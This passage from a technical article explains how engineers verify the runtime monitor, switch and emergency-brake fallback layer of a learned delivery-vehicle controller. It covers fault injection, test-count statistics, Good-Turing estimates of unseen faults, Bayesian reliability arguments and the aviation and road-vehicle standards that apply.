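| Monitor | Crash its software | The brake comes on when the monitor's regular signal stops |
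| Switch | Jam it so that the policy stays in control | A separate circuit cuts the motor power and applies the brake |
| Power | Disconnect the main battery during a stop | Springs keep the brake on |
| Timing | Delay the monitor's decision by 0.3 seconds | The switch treats the missing decision as a failure and brakes |

If the vehicle responds safely to a fault in all 59 test runs, we can be 95% confident that it responds safely to that fault at least 95% of the time. Testing ten faults this way would take 590 runs, many of them on a test bench.

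The switch also needs its own tests. He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, require a switch to avoid both repeated switching between controllers and sudden jumps that could damage the machine. Testers can check for both problems by making the measured distance fluctuate around the switching threshold. He and Schumann's design can phase controllers in and out gradually, which suits an aircraft taxiing slowly along a runway but would be too slow for the delivery vehicle's emergency brake.

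### 6. Run live takeovers

The vehicle then makes real emergency stops in front of a foam van, using the actual policy, monitor and brake. By the zero-failure formula, 299 is the smallest number of takeovers without a failure that shows a success rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence. Other targets require:

| Success rate to show | Takeovers with no failures | Takeovers with one failure |
|---|---|---|
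| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

At five minutes each, 299 takeovers take about 25 hours of track time. But a brake that fails only once in 1,000 takeovers has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299. If the team plans 473 takeovers and allows one failure, the same brake has a 92% chance of passing.

The team has to choose the number of takeovers and permitted failures in advance. A brake that succeeds in 99% of takeovers has a 5% chance of completing 299 without a failure, and five separate attempts raise its chance of passing at least once to 23%. If engineers change the brake after a failure, they should restart the count and report the earlier campaign too.

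The 299 stops also provide no evidence about ice if none of them took place on it.

### 7. Log demands and surprises in service

After release, the operator should log every takeover, missed intervention and fault, along with the hours driven. This log provides the denominators missing from the public robotaxi records. The operator can also use it to estimate how many kinds of fault nobody has seen yet.

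The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next fault will be of a new type. It divides the number of fault types that have appeared exactly once by the total number of faults in the log. If the log contains 40 faults and six are the only examples of their type, the chance is about 6/40, or 15%. This works because if one of the 40 faults were removed at random, there would be a 6 in 40 chance that the remaining log contained no other fault of that type.

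If the 40 faults occurred in 40 of the first 400 demands, the chance that the next demand involves a new type is about 6/400, or 1.5%. Once the team has added every logged type to its error model, this chance is a rough estimate of q, the share of demands with an unmodelled fault. If the fallback layer fails in half of those cases, unmodelled faults alone cause a failure in 0.75% of demands, which is most of the 1% that the claim allows.

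The Good-Turing estimate depends on several assumptions:

- **Independent faults from a stable mix:** a cold winter, a software update or a batch of bad brake pads breaks this assumption.
- **Complete records:** a dirty lidar window may leave no trace in the log.
- **Consistent categories:** if engineers log mud, leaves and frost on the lidar as three types instead of one, more types may appear only once, and the estimate rises.

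Forty faults are also a small sample. If four other types appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the true chance of a new type could be anywhere from almost zero to about a third. The estimate doesn't measure how dangerous a new fault would be.

### 8. Repeat what retraining invalidates

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only for the version of the software that the team tested. For a fallback layer, the effect of retraining depends on the evidence:

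| Evidence | After the policy is retrained |
|---|---|
| Proofs and hardware tests of the brake | Keep them if the vehicle hasn't changed |
| Injected faults | Repeat the timing tests if the new network needs more computing time |
| Handover states and demand rate | Collect them again |
| Live takeovers | Reweight them if the new handovers fall within the tested conditions, otherwise run more |

Suppose the old policy made 10% of its handovers on bends and the new one makes 40%. The earlier tests included 30 stops on bends and 269 on straight roads, all successful. These results give upper bounds on the failure rate of 9.5% on bends and 1.1% on straight roads, so the weighted bound for the new policy is about 4.5%. Both bounds hold simultaneously with at least 90% confidence. The old tests therefore no longer support the 99% claim, and the team needs more stops on bends.

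### The dispute over very low failure rates

A success rate of 99% is far below what aviation requires. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, one copy would run for about 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running together would run for about 114 years before any of them failed.

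Engineers could also try fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. For one program from an earlier experiment, the extrapolated trend reached the required level after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli identify an exception relevant to fallback layers. A system that receives few inputs in service needs much less testing, as long as testers can supply inputs quickly. If a program received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would be only 16 days.

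The delivery vehicle's brake is similar because it faces one demand per 1,000 hours. To keep collisions to one per billion hours, it may fail in at most one demand in a million. Showing this takes about three million takeovers without a failure, or 28 years of continuous testing on one track. Testers could finish in a year with thirty tracks, but the result would cover only conditions they can stage and would hold only if the demand rate stays the same. Butler and Finelli also warn that slow systems usually take longer to test per input, and that someone has to decide whether each result is correct.

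Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to reduce the testing required by using what engineers already know. Bayesian methods start with a prior distribution, which describes beliefs about the failure rate before testing, and update it with the test results. When tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the shape of the prior, and engineers can rarely justify a particular shape. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) ask assessors for much less than a full distribution, such as 80% confidence that the developers met their target. They then find the least favourable prior that fits this statement.

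Let ε be the target failure rate, θ the prior confidence that the system meets it, and p the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. After n demands without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most p is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For the delivery vehicle, suppose the target is one failure in 1,000 demands and the assessor wants 95% confidence in a rate of at most one in 100:

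| Prior confidence in the target | Takeovers needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 95% | 0 |

With 50% prior confidence, the Bayesian method needs more takeovers than the 299 required by the classical test. The classical confidence figure limits the chance that an unsafe brake would pass the test, whereas the Bayesian figure is the probability that the brake is good enough, given the prior and the results.

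A single failure also sharply increases the number of takeovers required. With 80% prior confidence and a failure rate that can't be below one in a million, the number rises from 173 to about 1,070. This is because under the prior that is then least favourable, a brake that meets its target almost never fails, so even one failure is strong evidence that it misses the target.

For the one-in-a-million claim, 90% prior confidence that the layer meets a target of one in ten million reduces the number of takeovers required from three million to about 830,000. The reduction is worthwhile, but that is still a huge number to test, and Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too demanding to verify in practice.

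The answer to Butler and Finelli therefore depends on the prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems, such as a safe stop that needs no machine learning, and on how often similarly verified systems proved free of faults. But as with the claim of a perfect backup, the 90% confidence has to cover the physical vehicle as well as the brake's software, and the Space Shuttle's early forecasts show how wrong such confidence can be. Conservative Bayesian inference is useful for claims like 99%, where a few hundred tests can expose a mistaken prior. At one in a billion, most of the confidence has to come from the prior, so Butler and Finelli's objection still stands.

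### What the standards require

Ashmore argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can quantify software reliability in some cases but probably not in all, so standards are unlikely to require it. Standards that apply to fallback layers mostly concern the design process and supporting evidence.

The most directly relevant standard is ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It lets developers use run-time assurance instead of verifying a complex function at design time. According to AI Standards Hub's *ASTM F 3269*, the standard includes requirements for determining safe boundaries, and a safety assessment determines how rigorously developers must verify each component. Cofer says an earlier version aimed to let developers change the learned function without recertifying the aircraft.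 He also questions whether the monitor and backup can be simpler to verify than the network.

US military aircraft have to meet the airworthiness criteria in the handbook MIL-HDBK-516C. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) examined two of its sections for a neural network with a safety filter. The paper found two criteria that were impractical to meet by verifying the network, one on software's contribution to hazards and one on verifying every function. It proposed an argument that the filter keeps the commands safe, supported by reviewed safety limits, a table of disturbance limits and tests of extreme cases. The argument covers only hazards that the filter's limits prevent, and it leaves fault mitigation to the handbook's existing methods.

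Civil aviation regulators are still developing their approach to machine learning. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page states that machine-learning systems cannot rely on traditional design assurance, and the agency published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024. EASA (2026), the European regulator, describes one proposal for detailed specifications and another for guidance. SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for airborne machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983.

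For road vehicles, UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that an autonomous product is safe, supported by evidence. ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when no component has failed, such as a camera that can't distinguish a grey van from the sky. Their treatment of unmodelled faults differs considerably:

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Treatment of unmodelled faults |
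|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269 | Active since November 2021 | Covers surprises from the learned function, while other faults depend on the safety assessment |
| MIL-HDBK-516C study | Research, not an official amendment | Covers only hazards that the filter's limits prevent |
| EASA proposals | Specifications proposed in November 2025, guidance in June 2026 | Developers should explain how they will detect unexpected behaviour after release |
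| FAA roadmap | A plan, which the FAA expects to update | Sets principles and priorities, not a validation method |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | Unsettled until publication |
| UL 4600 | Published | The safety case has to address unknowns and use feedback from service |
| ISO 21448 | Published | Developers should search for unknown hazardous scenarios and reduce the remaining risk |

ISO 21448 and UL 4600 address unknown faults most directly, but neither specifies how many tests would show that few remain. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky et al., 2026) describes aviation and space guidance as converging on an independent monitor for learned components, but notes that the documents do not form a single certification regime.

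Developers train many learned controllers with reinforcement learning, but this guidance was late to include it. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes specifications for supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them. EASA's 2026 guidance proposal adds reinforcement learning and explores more independent systems. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish their joint standard in June 2026. By October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed a target of 31 December 2026, with an analysis of the gaps for reinforcement learning due in June 2027.

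### Proof, testing or gradual release

Engineers disagree about which kind of evidence deserves the most effort. Some put proof first because it covers every state in the recoverable set and still holds after the controller is retrained. It can also reveal a design error before anyone builds the machine. But putting proof first concentrates effort on what the model already describes, and the parcel robot strayed several metres under a proven switch rule.

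Starting with tests exposes the design to real tyres, delays and sensor noise. But tests are expensive and cover a limited range of cases, and a few hundred takeovers can't support a claimed success rate much above 99%. Zheng and colleagues note that common test measures for neural networks, such as accuracy, provide limited evidence about the whole machine. They recommend using failures found in tests to correct the formal model, and using formal constraints to choose further tests.

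Gradual release with monitoring can reveal faults missing from both the model and the tests, but it exposes the public to some of the risk and produces evidence slowly. Fifty delivery vehicles driving ten hours a day would together face one demand every two days, so 299 demands would take about 20 months. Zhao and colleagues argue that extrapolating the trend in how often human drivers take over can't justify a safety claim, so counting takeovers isn't a faster alternative.

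The amount of evidence a fallback layer needs depends on how much harm its failure could do. A delivery vehicle moving at 3 metres per second can stop in 0.9 metres, and a collision at that speed has 9% of the energy of one at 10 metres per second. Its operator can reasonably start a slow, closely monitored service after a simple proof and a few hundred test stops. A large aircraft can't fly slowly enough to make a crash harmless, so its developers need much more evidence before the first flight without a safety pilot.

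Results from the slow service are only weak evidence that the fallback layer will work in a faster one. At 10 metres per second, the vehicle needs eleven times the stopping distance, and a lidar that reliably detects a low kerb from two metres away may miss it from twelve. Before raising the speed limit, the operator has to retest the assumptions, collect new handover states and run new live takeovers.
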